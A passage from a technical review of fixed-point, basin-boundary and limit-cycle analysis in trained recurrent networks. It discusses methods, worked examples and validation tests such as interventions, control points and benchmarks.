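ψ is zero only at x = 0, the boundary between the two attractors. It also gives exact travel times. For example, ψ is 0.10 at x = 0.1 and 2.06 at x = 0.9, about 20.5 times as large, so travelling from x = 0.1 to x = 0.9 takes ln 20.5, or 3.0 time units. With s in place of x, the same formula solves the two-dimensional example and is zero along its curved boundary.

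A trained network usually has no such formula, so Dabholkar and Barak train a second, feed-forward network to approximate ψ. They sample many states and penalise the squared difference between ∇ψ · F and λψ. A function that is zero everywhere would make that difference zero, so they discourage this solution by dividing the penalty by the same quantity calculated with the two terms taken from different, randomly paired states.

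Some functions satisfy the equation but do not mark the basin boundary. For example, multiplying the exact solution above by 1 where x is positive and by 0 where x is negative gives a function that is zero throughout one basin, not only at the boundary. Dabholkar and Barak therefore add a penalty equal to the square of ψ's average divided by ψ's variance, which favours functions that are positive in one basin and negative in the other.

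A function can also find one boundary and miss another. If x and y each follow the equation above independently, the boundaries lie along both axes, but a function of x alone satisfies the equation and finds only one. The remedy is to locate points on the different boundaries by bisection, sample states around each point, train several functions, and take their geometric mean, which is zero wherever any one of them is zero.

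Dabholkar and Barak tried this on a three-unit network that stores two bits and has four stable points. They used two functions, each of which located one boundary. From one starting state, a push chosen using ψ moved the network to a different attractor, while a push of the same size aimed straight at that attractor failed, as in the two-dimensional example.

They also studied a 64-unit network that stores one bit. To check the boundary, they drew random smooth curves through the 64-dimensional space from one stable point to the other. They ran the network from 100 states along each curve to see where the destination changed, and the zeros of ψ fell close to those places. Reaching the nearest zero of ψ they could find also took a shorter push than reaching any of the crossings on the curves or the crossing on the straight line towards the other stable point.

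The training states all came from around a single boundary point, and the curves all ran between the two stable points. The good agreement is therefore evidence only about that part of the boundary. Dabholkar and Barak acknowledge that they have no guarantee linking the error in the equation to the error in the boundary's position. Training took only about five minutes, which leaves an analyst time to check ψ against new bisections in the directions that the task's inputs push the state.

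### Building the boundary of a ReLU network

In a ReLU network, an analyst can construct a basin boundary piece by piece. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann and colleagues compute a saddle's stable manifold, which is the set of states that converge to the saddle. If the saddle has only one unstable direction, this set has one dimension fewer than the state space and can separate two basins.

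The algorithm starts in the saddle's own linear region, where the decaying eigenvectors span the stable manifold exactly. It then extends the manifold as follows:

1. Sample points on the known piece and run the network backwards from them into neighbouring regions.
2. Fit a flat or curved piece to the points that arrive in each new region.
3. Repeat from the new pieces.

To run a step backwards, the algorithm has to invert a matrix that depends on which units were on at the previous step. It starts from a guess at that combination of units, checks it by running the network forwards, and tries neighbouring combinations if it was wrong.

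This works only if the network is invertible, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state. Eisenmann and colleagues encourage this during training by penalising regions whose Jacobian has a negative determinant. An analyst can't add this penalty to an existing network without changing the network they have to explain. If the network is not invertible, the stable manifold can consist of several separate pieces, and the algorithm may find only the piece that contains the saddle. Calculating the determinants first is therefore worthwhile, because opposite signs in neighbouring regions mean that the update folds the state space over itself and is not invertible.

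One of their examples is a 15-unit network trained to choose between two options. Its stable points were about 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so the two choices were about equally easy to disturb. Another is a 25-unit network fitted to recordings from a cortical neuron, in which a stable point represents the resting neuron and a 38-step cycle represents repeated firing. The resting point was about 1.2 from the boundary, while the cycle came no closer than about 2.3, so in this model a smaller push is enough to start the firing than to stop it.

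The distances in the neuron model are less certain than those in the decision network. Eisenmann and colleagues score each boundary by comparing how closely its points approach the saddle with how closely random states do. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the decision network's boundary scored about 0.95 and the neuron model's about 0.76.

The method cannot find a basin boundary if the analyst has not found the saddle it belongs to. It also fails where chaotic dynamics fold the boundary into a fractal. A boundary may also contain no fixed point. In two of the team's two-dimensional test systems, the boundary of a stable fixed point's basin was the stable manifold of an unstable cycle of three or four states.

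### Cycles and the signs of them

Dabholkar and Barak give a simple example in which both the attractors and the boundary are cycles. A state at radius r and angle θ follows

dr/dt = (r − 2) − (r − 2)³
dθ/dt = 1

Every state circles the origin at the same rate while its radius moves towards 1 or 3. The circle of radius 2 is an unstable cycle that separates the two basins. The system can store a bit, but it has no fixed points, and q never falls below about 0.4, so no reasonable speed threshold would reveal the memory. The zeros of the learned function ψ still fell on the basin boundary at radius 2.

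These equations have no fixed point only because the velocity is undefined at the origin. In a smooth two-dimensional system, every cycle encloses at least one fixed point. Continuous-time networks with a leak and bounded feedback also have at least one, whatever their size. A complete search of such a network will therefore find a fixed point, perhaps a single unstable one inside both cycles.

An analyst who finds only unstable fixed points should suspect a cycle or a more complicated attractor. Activity in the network is bounded, so if every fixed point is unstable, most states must end up on one of these. A cycle may also exist alongside stable fixed points. In that case, the sign of a cycle is a state that keeps moving at much the same speed through a long period of constant input.

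The standard tool for confirming a cycle is the Poincaré map, which records the state once per cycle. The cycle is a fixed point of this map, so the analyst can linearise the map around it. The resulting eigenvalues, called Floquet multipliers, are the factors by which small displacements grow or shrink in one cycle. In the example, a cycle lasts 2π time units. Displacements in radius decay at a rate of 2 near the stable cycles and grow at a rate of 1 near the unstable one, so the multiplier is e^(−4π) ≈ 0.0000035 for the stable cycles and e^(2π) ≈ 535 for the unstable one.

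### Memories that differ only in timing

In *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, Pals, Macke and Barak (2024) trained networks to store information in the timing of an oscillation. A 512-unit network received a reference oscillation throughout each 0.8-second trial and a brief pulse of one of two stimuli. It then had to produce its own oscillation, with the correct timing for the two stimuli half a cycle apart.

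In one type of solution, both memories followed roughly the same loop in the plane of the network's recurrent activity. They differed only in where the state was on the loop at a given moment in the reference oscillation. A plot of that plane would show two overlapping loops, with no obvious sign of the memory. Freezing the input would not reveal it either, because that would stop the reference oscillation needed to tell the two memories apart.

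Pals and colleagues replaced the irregular reference used in training with a sine wave and recorded the network's state once per period. From 16 starting states, the recorded states quickly converged on one of two points, each corresponding to a cycle, and they confirmed from the Floquet multipliers that both cycles were stable. When they held one stimulus on and increased its strength past a critical value, only that stimulus's cycle remained stable. A strong enough pulse therefore moves the network to the correct cycle, and the network stays there after the pulse ends, even though the other cycle becomes stable again.

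A simplified equation shows how timing can hold a bit. Let δ be the phase difference between the network's oscillation and the reference, and suppose that

dδ/dt = −k sin(2δ), with k > 0

The phase difference has two stable values, 0 and half a cycle, separated by unstable values a quarter of a cycle away. The memory is a fixed point of the phase difference, although the activity keeps oscillating. Pals and colleagues extracted a more complicated coupling of this kind from their trained network. Two oscillators with the extracted coupling had two stable trajectories close to those of the full network.

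The memory also depended on the reference oscillation. Both cycles were stable only within certain ranges of the oscillation's amplitude and frequency, and at a low frequency both were stable only if the amplitude was also low. As with fixed points, an analyst has to repeat the analysis over the range of inputs the network receives.

Other networks solved the same task with two well-separated loops, and the average activity of many units differed between the two memories. Averaging each unit's activity over a cycle would reveal that kind of memory but could miss one that depends on timing alone. When averages don't distinguish the stored values, the analyst should compare states at the same phase of the input.

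### Slow points or cycles during a delay

Pals and colleagues' task required an oscillating output, so it isn't surprising that the networks learned cycles. Networks can also learn cycles when nothing in the task repeats. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained networks to wait for a set delay before responding. Some networks moved slowly along a line of slow points until it was time to respond. Others timed the response by travelling part of the way round a cycle. Both kinds gave the right output during the trial, but afterwards the first settled into constant activity while the second kept repeating the response.

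A network's mechanism can change during training. In one 100-unit network, a line of slow points formed first. With more training it curved, and eventually a cycle replaced it. A fixed-point analysis from early in training would therefore be wrong for the finished network, even though the network does the same task at both stages.

Kurtkaya and colleagues then trained more than 35,000 networks on a version with two cues and two responses. Longer delays made cycles more common. When the output also had to return to zero after the response, the solutions based on slow points disappeared even at short delays. Since this small change to the task altered the mechanism, a phase portrait from one task may not apply to a similar one.

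Their explanation involves the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. They analysed two simplified models, each with one adjustable parameter, in which the delay and the response both last T time constants. Training becomes unstable above a learning rate of about 9.1/T⁴ for the slow-point model and 1/(24T²) for the cycle model. These limits are equal when T is about 15, and for longer delays the cycle model can be trained at a higher learning rate. The exact crossover may not apply to full networks, but the models explain why long delays favour cycles.

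Other studies find mixed mechanisms. *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly* reports stable fixed points, stable cycles and combinations of the two in networks trained on the same memory task. In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, some networks followed a cycle when a cue was off and moved towards a strong fixed point when it was on. An analyst who searched only with the cue on would have missed the cycle.

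Running a network past the end of the trial is a simple way to tell a line of slow points from a cycle, and it also reveals slow cycles on ring memories. But the cycle that eventually appears may not store the information. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes networks that had to compare two frequencies separated by a delay of 30 time units. The networks encoded the input in the amplitude of a temporary oscillation, and their activity took longer than the delay to converge to a cycle.

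Convergence to the cycle was measured by comparing each state with the state one period later. If the difference is still large when the delay ends, the Floquet multipliers of the final cycle describe behaviour the network does not reach during the task.

### How "not" changes the next word

Brief responses are easy to miss because the state soon returns to the slow points. Two studies of sentiment classifiers show how a largely correct explanation can leave out these responses.

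In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that their networks were essentially counting favourable and unfavourable words along a line attractor. In the linear approximation, a word x that comes k steps before the end of a review contributes

λᵏ r (ℓᵀ J_inp x)

to the final state along the slowest mode. J_inp, the matrix of input derivatives, gives the word's immediate effect on the state. The left eigenvector ℓ determines how much of that effect enters the mode, and the right eigenvector r is the direction in which the network stores it. Since λ is close to 1, a word counts for almost the same wherever it appears. Neutral words contributed little, and r pointed along the line attractor. The team found much the same arrangement in four types of network and three sets of reviews.

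Adding up word scores cannot explain how a network handles "not bad", because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Maheswaranathan and colleagues recognised this gap and suspected that their networks had some unknown way of handling negation. On Yelp reviews, their gated networks were between 95.05% and 95.84% accurate, compared with 93.37% for a bag-of-words model, which adds up a fixed score for each word. On IMDB film reviews, however, the bag-of-words model was more accurate than all four recurrent networks, so comparing accuracy there did not reveal the gap.

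A small system shows why fixed points do not reveal this kind of effect:

s(t+1) = s(t) + (1 + m(t))v(t)
m(t+1) = 0.5m(t) + n(t)

Here s is a running total, v is the score of the current word, and m is a temporary modifier. The input n is −2 for the word "not" and 0 for other words. With no input, the fixed points form the line m = 0, and the eigenvalues are 1 along the line and 0.5 away from it.

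After "not", m is −2, so "good", with a score of 1, changes the total by −1 instead of +1. The reversal comes from the product of m and v, which disappears when the analyst linearises around a fixed point with no input. The portrait would show a perfect line attractor and a fast mode that seems unimportant.

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Niru Maheswaranathan and David Sussillo looked for the missing mechanism. They first shuffled the words in each test review. Shuffling would not affect a network that only counted words, but it lowered the accuracy of their best network, a GRU, by about 4%. It had little effect on a network without gates, which also failed to distinguish "not awesome" from "awesome". Counting may therefore explain nearly all of what the ungated network does.

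The shuffled GRU did slightly worse than a bag-of-words model, probably because shuffling can put "not" in front of the wrong word as well as removing context.

To find the words responsible, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started from a state on the line attractor, gave the network one word, and measured how much J_inp changed. The corresponding quantity in the small system is the effect of v on s, 1 + m, which "not" changes from 1 to −1. They repeated the measurement for the 10,000 most common words. Most had little effect, but some changed J_inp substantially, including "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious words such as "zero" and "poisoning".

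These words pushed the state off the line attractor, and it returned over about 5 to 10 words. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where the state went. Negating words such as "not" and intensifying words such as "extremely" moved it to different parts of the plane defined by these directions. The usual plot of the two directions in which activity varied most did not show these movements, which is another reason the earlier analysis missed them.

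Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed these directions by setting the state's component in a three-dimensional version of this subspace to zero at every word. The network now treated "not awesome" much like "awesome", but it still added up favourable and unfavourable words. Across the test set, accuracy fell about as much as it did after shuffling. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect, so the loss was specific to the directions they had identified.

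They also traced the effect to individual modes, using a GRU trained on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubled the score of the next word and "not" reversed the scores of the next four. They linearised the network at points on its line attractor and found a very fast mode linked to "extremely" and an oscillating pair of modes linked to "not". Removing the state's component along the fast mode eliminated the effect of "extremely" on "bad". Removing its component along the oscillating pair did the same for "not", even with neutral words in between.

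An analyst who kept only the slow modes would have discarded all three of these modes. The fixed-point analysis already included their eigenvalues, but the analyst could not have told from the eigenvalues alone that these modes change the effect of later words. Fast modes can also matter for other reasons, such as the brief amplification that non-normal matrices produce.

The line attractor explains most of the network's accuracy, but the GRU also has a modest, useful advantage over a bag-of-words model, mostly because of its brief responses to context. In the 2020 comparison on Yelp reviews, the bag-of-words model scored 93.57% and the GRU 95.84%, so the GRU made about 35% fewer errors. Adding temporary modifiers to the bag-of-words model, along with extra weight for words near the beginning and end of a review, raised its score to 95.63%, which closed about 90% of the gap.

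The extra weight at the beginning comes from the GRU's starting state, which is off the line attractor and has much the same effect as the word "extremely". Removing the starting state's component in the modifier plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17%, or 68 reviews.

Words near the end of a review count for more because their initial effect is larger than their lasting one. Two modes, with time constants of about 7 and 20 words, produce most of this difference. Adding 50 blank words to the end of each review gives the extra effect time to fade. This reduced test accuracy by only 0.05%, or 20 reviews, which could easily be chance. The network also classified about 1,000 fewer training reviews correctly, which is better evidence that the effect is real, though small.

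Shuffling does not suit every task, because the order of inputs may matter. A more general check is to measure the response to input A alone, to input B alone, and to A followed by B. If the network only adds its inputs, the change in output after both should equal the sum of the changes after each, allowing for any change that occurs without input. In the small system, "not" alone changes the total by 0 and "good" alone by +1, but "not good" changes it by −1, which is 2 less than the sum. Repeating the test with longer gaps between A and B shows how long A continues to affect the response to B.

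## Testing whether the network uses the mechanism

A trained network can have a fixed point that contributes nothing to its task. To see how, take two copies of the one-unit network with no connection between them:

dx/dt = −x + 1.5 tanh(x)
dy/dt = −y + 1.5 tanh(y)

Input pulses reach only x, and the output depends only on x. Each of the two units has three resting values, so the pair has nine fixed points, of which four are stable, four are saddles with one unstable direction, and one has two unstable directions. A complete and accurate phase portrait would look like a two-bit memory, but the task uses only one of those bits.

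Watching the network run might not reveal the mistake, because if y starts at a random value on each trial, the state will settle at all four stable points across trials. The mistake becomes clear when the analyst moves y from one resting value to the other and the output stays the same.

The table lists the main tests of a proposed mechanism, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Test | What a good result supports | How it can mislead |
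|---|---|---|
| Trajectories pass close to the point | The point lies where the network operates | Idle points can lie there too |
| The point does better than matched control points | It matters that this state is a fixed point | The controls may be badly matched |
| The portrait predicts responses to new inputs | The account holds beyond the data used to build it | Another mechanism may give the same predictions |
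| Altering the point or mode changes the output as predicted | The network depends on it | The change may take the state outside its usual range |
| The method recovers a known mechanism from a similar network | The method can tell the rival mechanisms apart | The known network may differ from the one under study |

Recovering a known mechanism is a test of the method, so an analyst still needs an intervention on the network under study.

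### The saddles of the three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak tested one of the saddles in their three-bit memory network. The network has 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input.

Sussillo and Barak found 26 fixed points in 600 searches. Eight are the stored memories, and 16 are saddles with one growing direction each. When they started the network slightly away from one of these saddles along its growing direction, the state moved to a memory. Some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them, which does not happen in networks designed by hand to store patterns. The other two fixed points have four growing directions each. Trajectories from these two points seem to connect three memories, but Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for the points.

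To test whether the network uses the saddles, they chose one transition, in which the first bit flips from −1 to +1 while the other two stay at −1. They raised the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. With larger pulses, the trajectory came closer to a saddle before falling back to the old memory. Beyond a certain size, the pulse carried the state to the new memory instead.

This is good evidence that the saddle lies on the boundary between the two memories at the place where this input crosses it, but weaker evidence that the saddle affects a normal transition. Raising the pulse size moves the state at the end of the pulse along a continuous path from one basin to another, so the path must cross a boundary. Since a state exactly on a boundary usually settles at a saddle, some pulse size was likely to bring the network close to one, and the experiment's main contribution was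 to identify which one.

Borderline pulses bring the network closest to the saddle, but during the task it receives only full-size pulses. The saddle helps determine the smallest pulse that can flip the bit, which matters for the network's resistance to noise. This does not establish whether the saddle also shapes the path of a full-size transition.

The test covered one of the 24 transitions, so it doesn't show whether the other saddles play the same role or what the spare saddles do. The two points with four growing directions might matter when pulses arrive on two or three inputs at once. An analyst could check this by repeating the experiment with simultaneous pulses.

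### Control points

It is hard to judge whether a trajectory passes "close" to a fixed point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. An analyst needs to compare that distance with how close the trajectory would come to an arbitrary state in the same region. Most fixed-point analyses don't include this comparison, but *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example of it.

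The team studied untrained tanh networks whose random weights are strong enough to make the activity chaotic. These networks have an enormous number of fixed points. For very strong weights, the team's formula implies that the number grows roughly as e^(0.26N), which is about 3 × 10¹¹ for 100 units. In large networks, all the fixed points are unstable. The trajectories stay farther from the origin than the fixed points do, and in very large networks the two occupy separate shells.

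Because the network has billions of fixed points, its activity could come near one by chance. Stubenrauch and colleagues therefore generated random states with the same statistics as the activity and measured the distance from each to the nearest fixed point. The network's real trajectory was closer to fixed points than these random states were.

They also tested whether it matters that the points are truly fixed. They kept each fixed point's activity values but drew new random weights, so the same state was no longer a fixed point. Almost all random states near a real fixed point initially moved towards it, because perturbations there decay in most directions. Many more states moved away from the matched non-fixed points.

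Their formula shows how the leftover speed produces this difference. Suppose the point has speed s, the surrounding states are at distance d, and the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie within a circle of radius R. The fraction of surrounding states that initially move away is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

√(N / (R² + 2 + (s/d)²))

With 100 units and R = 2, the fraction is about 0.002% at a true fixed point. It rises to 17% if s is ten times d and to 37% if s is 30 times d. Very close to a non-fixed point, the fraction approaches 50% because the constant velocity carries every state in the same direction.

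The team also calculated the effect for almost-fixed points, with speeds of a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the ordinary value. At the distance where the trajectory typically passes fixed points, even a small remaining speed weakened the attraction. Analysts who treat slow points as fixed points should therefore check that the two are equivalent at the distances where trajectories typically pass them.

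Fixed points did less well at predicting the trajectory's velocity. The velocity predicted by linearising at the nearest fixed point had an average correlation of about 0.5 with the true velocity. This is much better than chance, since two unrelated directions in 100 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.1 in magnitude, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees between the predicted and actual directions.

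The team compared this with linearising at displaced copies of the current state, which are not fixed points. Moving the copy towards or away from the origin had little effect on the prediction's accuracy, but rotating it away from the current state quickly made the prediction worse. The angle between the trajectory and the nearest fixed point explained most of the error from linearising at that point. This suggests that linearising at an ordinary state at the same angle would predict the velocity about as well, provided that the linear system included the constant term.

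The results may not apply to trained networks, which usually have far fewer fixed points and more orderly activity, but the same design can be used on them. For each saddle in a portrait, an analyst could draw 100 control states from the subspace that contains most of the network's activity, at the same distance from the origin as the saddle. If trajectories come as close to a typical control state as to the saddle, closeness is not evidence that the network uses the saddle. To test the linear description, the analyst should instead use ordinary states that are as far from the recorded trajectory as the fixed point is. If linearising at those states works equally well, the good fit shows that the network is nearly linear in that region, not that the fixed point organises the computation.

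### Predictions and interventions

A portrait should also predict how the network will respond to inputs the analyst has not yet tried. Borderline inputs test this best, because almost any account of a memory network predicts that a full-size pulse will flip the bit.

Near a saddle x\* with one growing direction, the sign of ℓᵀ(x − x\*) predicts which side a state x will go to, where ℓ is the left eigenvector for that direction. An analyst can write down these predictions for several hundred pulses of random size and duration, then run the network and count the errors. The saddle is useful to the explanation only if it predicts the outcomes better than a simple baseline rule, such as "the state will go to the nearest memory".

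The delay before a transition provides a more specific prediction. If a pulse leaves the state at a small distance d from the boundary, the displacement along the growing direction follows d·e^(λt), so the time it takes to leave the saddle's neighbourhood is

(1/λ) ln(L/d)

where L is the size of the neighbourhood. Each time the pulse gets ten times closer to the critical size, the delay should increase by ln(10)/λ. In the one-unit network, λ is 0.5 at the unstable point, so the increase should be about 4.6 time units. If the delays in a trained network match the eigenvalue of the proposed saddle, the test has linked that particular saddle to the timing of the transition, which closeness alone can't do.

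Such predictions can also rule out a mechanism. For example, the cascade Hannagan proposed failed to predict the order in which neurons peaked.

Interventions are a stronger test because they change the part of the network that is supposed to implement the mechanism. Examples so far include pushing the state across a separatrix and removing the component of the state along one mode. Adding noise to all the weights is less informative about a particular mechanism because it alters many parts of the network at once.

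Another test is to move a fixed point by a known amount. A constant input of 0.1 puts the one-unit network's lower stable point at −1.10 and its unstable point at −0.21. A brief upward push from the lower point should therefore flip the bit if it exceeds 0.89, instead of 1.29. A downward push from the upper point should flip it back only if it exceeds 1.65. The portrait predicts the direction and size of each change, so an unrelated mechanism is unlikely to match by accident.

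In a larger network, an analyst can use the formula for how fixed points move with the input to find a small constant input that shifts the saddle. A good control is a constant input of the same size that should leave the boundary where it is. Both inputs should keep the state within the range that occurs during the task, because a large enough input will disrupt almost any network.

If disabling a saddle doesn't change the network's output, the network may still normally use that saddle. The three-bit network has spare saddles, so if an analyst disabled one, the transition might pass another instead. Recording which saddle the borderline trajectories approach before and after the change would help to show whether this had happened.

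### A memory without an attractor

Some networks hold information for a long time without a slow mode. Consider a chain of ten units in which each unit drives the next:

dz₁/dt = −z₁
dz_k/dt = −z_k + z_(k−1), for k = 2 to 10

The only fixed point has every unit at zero, and all the eigenvalues of J there are −1. If a disturbance decayed at the rate given by the eigenvalues, less than 1% of it would remain after 5 time units. But if a pulse sets the first unit to 1, the activity passes down the chain, and the total across the ten units is still 0.97 after 5 time units. It falls to 0.46 after 10 and to 0.005 after 20, once the signal has passed the last unit.

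If several pulses arrive within the memory's span, the chain's total activity is close to their sum, so the chain works as an integrator. A chain of D units can hold information for about D time constants. The stages can also be patterns of activity spread across all the units. Such a network is called functionally feed-forward, and its connections look like those of any densely connected recurrent network. A line attractor also integrates, but it uses feedback to cancel the leak along one direction.

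In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested whether a common method in neuroscience can tell the two apart. Experimenters record some of the neurons in a circuit, train a model to reproduce the recordings, and analyse the model's fixed points to infer how the circuit works. The team replaced the real circuit with artificial networks whose mechanisms they knew.

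One integrator was a line attractor network and the other was a feed-forward network, each with 500 neurons. In the line attractor network, the largest eigenvalue of the connectivity matrix was 0.999 and the others were 0.2, which gives time constants of 1,000 and 1.25. In the feed-forward network, all the eigenvalues were zero, so every time constant was 1. Extra connections from each stage to the last one kept the feed-forward network's activity approximately low-dimensional, like the line attractor network's.

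The team then recorded 25 neurons from each network for 50 time units and fitted a linear model with five internal variables to each set of recordings. They gave the models the true input, which experimenters often don't know. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both appeared to be line attractors.

A standard score for line attractors is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the slowest time constant to the next slowest. Earlier work treats a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both fitted models scored above 6, so each model's slowest time constant was more than 64 times its next slowest. The true scores are about 9.6 for the line attractor network and 0 for the feed-forward one.

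Five variables without feedback can hold a signal for only about five time constants. To reproduce a longer memory, the model needs a self-sustaining mode, whatever mechanism the original network used. The usual practice of choosing the smallest model that explains most of the activity makes this worse, because it would select at most two variables for these two integrators.

A simplified case shows how leaving a neuron unrecorded can make a fitted model show feedback that doesn't exist. Suppose noise drives a plain chain of 500 neurons and the experimenter records only the last one. Qian and colleagues' covariance formula implies that the activity of the last two neurons has a correlation of about 0.96, so the unrecorded input closely resembles the recorded neuron's own activity. The best linear fit therefore gives the recorded neuron a connection of 0.96 to itself and a time constant of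 about 25, when the true values are 0 and 1.

For a fixed number of recorded neurons, the fitted model provably approaches a perfect line attractor as the chain grows. Networks with normal connectivity matrices don't have this problem. With unlimited data, the fitted time constants can't exceed the longest one in the original network, and the method recovers a true line attractor even from a small sample of neurons.

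The errors are more varied in nonlinear networks. In one set of examples, tanh networks with non-normal, rank-2 connectivity had eigenvalues of 0.5 ± 0.5i, so the resting state at zero was stable. Models fitted to a small fraction of the neurons had eigenvalues with real parts above 1, which made the resting state unstable and produced cycles that the original network did not have. Four fitting methods gave the wrong attractors. In other examples, the fitted model had extra stable fixed points or lacked some that the original had. In less structured networks, fitting still overestimated the eigenvalues even when the model had 200 additional units to represent the unobserved neurons.

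A fixed-point analysis of any of these fitted models could correctly describe the model, which does have the line attractor or cycle and would respond to interventions accordingly. The mistake is to assume that the recorded network works the same way. More searches or a stricter speed threshold can't correct this mistake, because it arose before the fixed-point analysis began.

To check the mechanism, the experimenter has to disturb the original network. In the ten-unit chain, adding 1 to the first unit or to the last immediately raises the total by 1. After 5 time units, 97% of the effect remains if the push was to the first unit, but only 0.7% if it was to the last. In a symmetric line attractor whose output measures the position along the line, two pushes with the same immediate effect on the output would also have the same lasting effect. Qian and colleagues recommend disturbing neural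 activity directly, and other researchers have begun to do this with a proposed line attractor in the hypothalamus.

With access to all the weights, no units are unobserved, but a chain can still look like a line attractor. In a plain chain of 500 units, every eigenvalue of J is −1, but its smallest singular value is about 0.003. A speed threshold therefore accepts slow states over 300 times farther from the fixed point than expected from the eigenvalues. Long simulations from those states would all end at zero.

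### Benchmarks with known dynamics

In *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025), Versteeg, McCart and colleagues provide a standard way to test whether fitted models recover the right dynamics. They trained networks on the three-bit memory task, a set of 15 cognitive tasks, and control of a simulated arm with six muscles. They then used the networks' activity to generate artificial recordings of neurons firing. Because the original networks are available, anyone who fits a model to these recordings can compare its fixed points with those of the original network.

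The benchmark confirms that a model can reproduce the recordings accurately without matching the original network. The team fitted 30 models, each with between 3 and 64 internal variables, to the three-bit data. The smallest models could not reproduce the activity well. Larger models did better, but they contained more activity that had no counterpart in the original network. These extra dimensions can have their own fixed points, which an analyst could mistake for part of the mechanism.

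One of the benchmark's measures can detect this without access to the original network, by testing how well a linear map recovers the model's internal state from its predicted firing rates. If the recovery is poor, the model contains activity that has little or no effect on its predictions, so the recordings are not evidence for that activity. In the three-bit tests, this measure closely tracked a direct comparison with the true network.

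The problem is harder when the model also has to infer the inputs. Versteeg and colleagues compared models that differed in how strongly training penalised complicated inputs. Two models had almost identical internal activity, close to that of the true network, but only the one that inferred the inputs accurately had the expected fixed points.

The one-unit network shows how the same activity can come from different fixed points. Take any run of the network with input u(t), and define a new input

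v(t) = 1.5 tanh(x(t)) + u(t)

The equation dx/dt = −x + v(t) then produces exactly the same activity. But at zero input it has a single fixed point and no memory, because the input now carries the stored value. In some of the benchmark models, the inferred inputs resembled the stored values instead of brief pulses. Plotting the inferred inputs can therefore reveal the mistake if they stay on during a delay in which the experiment presented nothing.

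The benchmark compares fixed points visually, and the published comparison shows only two fitted models. A numerical score would make it easier to compare methods. After aligning the two networks' activities, an analyst could match each true fixed point with the nearest recovered one, count the missing and extra points, and compare the unstable directions and time constants of the matched points. The score should also cover the intermediate step of searching the original network for fixed points, because that search can miss some too.

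### Agreement and variety across trained networks

A mechanism found in one trained network may be an accident of that training run. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) looked for features that many networks share. They planned to train 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with 30 networks for each of 96 designs. The designs combined four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights.

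For the three-bit memory, they turned each portrait into a graph. They started the network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded how often it went to each of the others. The graphs were much the same across architectures. The shape of the activity varied more, but it tended to be similar in networks with the same architecture or activation function.

The example Maheswaranathan and colleagues show has eight stable points and saddles with one, two and three growing directions. The idealised three-bit memory has the same types of point. The 2013 search found no saddles with two or three growing directions, which adds to the evidence that its list of points was incomplete.

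The other tasks gave similar results. Networks that generated sine waves had one fixed point for each input level, with a pair of complex eigenvalues corresponding to a frequency close to the correct one. Networks that added up one of two noisy inputs all had approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of the fixed points depended on the activation function. Networks without gates used a single slow mode, while LSTMs and GRUs spread the sum over many modes with eigenvalues near 1. An analysis of one architecture could therefore describe another's general mechanism correctly but get the number of modes wrong.

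The comparison misses some of the variety among networks because it works only on networks with equal numbers of fixed points. The team discarded every network that differed from the most common number. These were less than 10% of the networks, but they are the ones most likely to work differently. Finding no grouping by architecture also doesn't show that all the networks are alike, because two runs of the same architecture can differ.

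*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical hyperparameters learned qualitatively different solutions on several tasks. The study reduced each network's dynamics to a graph and used the graphs to sort the solutions into a handful of classes. A network's responses to the trained stimuli only partly predicted its class, so testing it only on those stimuli may not reveal which solution it has learned.

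*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* also reports that networks trained on the same task with the same objective developed different internal structures. The relative independence of the group of neurons that produces the slow theta rhythm mostly persisted between runs. The paper recommends checking several independent runs to separate persistent features from accidents of training.

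These findings are compatible, partly because some tasks allow more solutions than others. A three-bit memory has to hold eight distinct values for unpredictable lengths of time, and eight stable points are a natural way to hold them. A task with a short delay allows more solutions, which is why networks that remember an angle can have different numbers of fixed points and why some networks time a response with a cycle. Whether two networks count as similar also depends on the level of detail, since both can have an approximate line attractor but differ in how many modes they use or how the state drifts along the line.

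Training also favours some solutions over others. When Qian and Pehlevan penalised networks for resembling earlier ones, they found solutions in every task they tried that did not rely on fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds. These alternatives sometimes performed better in difficult conditions outside the training range. If ordinary training runs agree on a mechanism, that is therefore evidence that training tends to produce it, but it doesn't show that the task requires it.

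The number of training runs also limits the conclusion. If ten independently trained networks all share a feature, up to 26% of networks trained the same way could still lack it, at 95% confidence. If 40 networks all share it, the limit is about 7%.

Even if the phase portraits of several networks agree perfectly, this does not show that the networks use the feature. Repeating the same intervention in each network is therefore more informative than finding similar portraits.

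### What a report should contain

A reader needs six pieces of information to judge a fixed-point analysis. The right-hand column lists them for the one-unit network with a feedback weight of 1.5.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The values held constant, when they occur in the task, and the range searched | Zero between pulses; three fixed points for inputs between about −0.21 and +0.21, one outside that range |
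| Definition of q | The formula, number of units, time step and number format | ½F², one unit, continuous time, 64-bit |
| Threshold sweep | The groups of points at each threshold, their lengths, and the drift during the task | Three groups at every threshold below about 0.022, each shrinking towards a single point |
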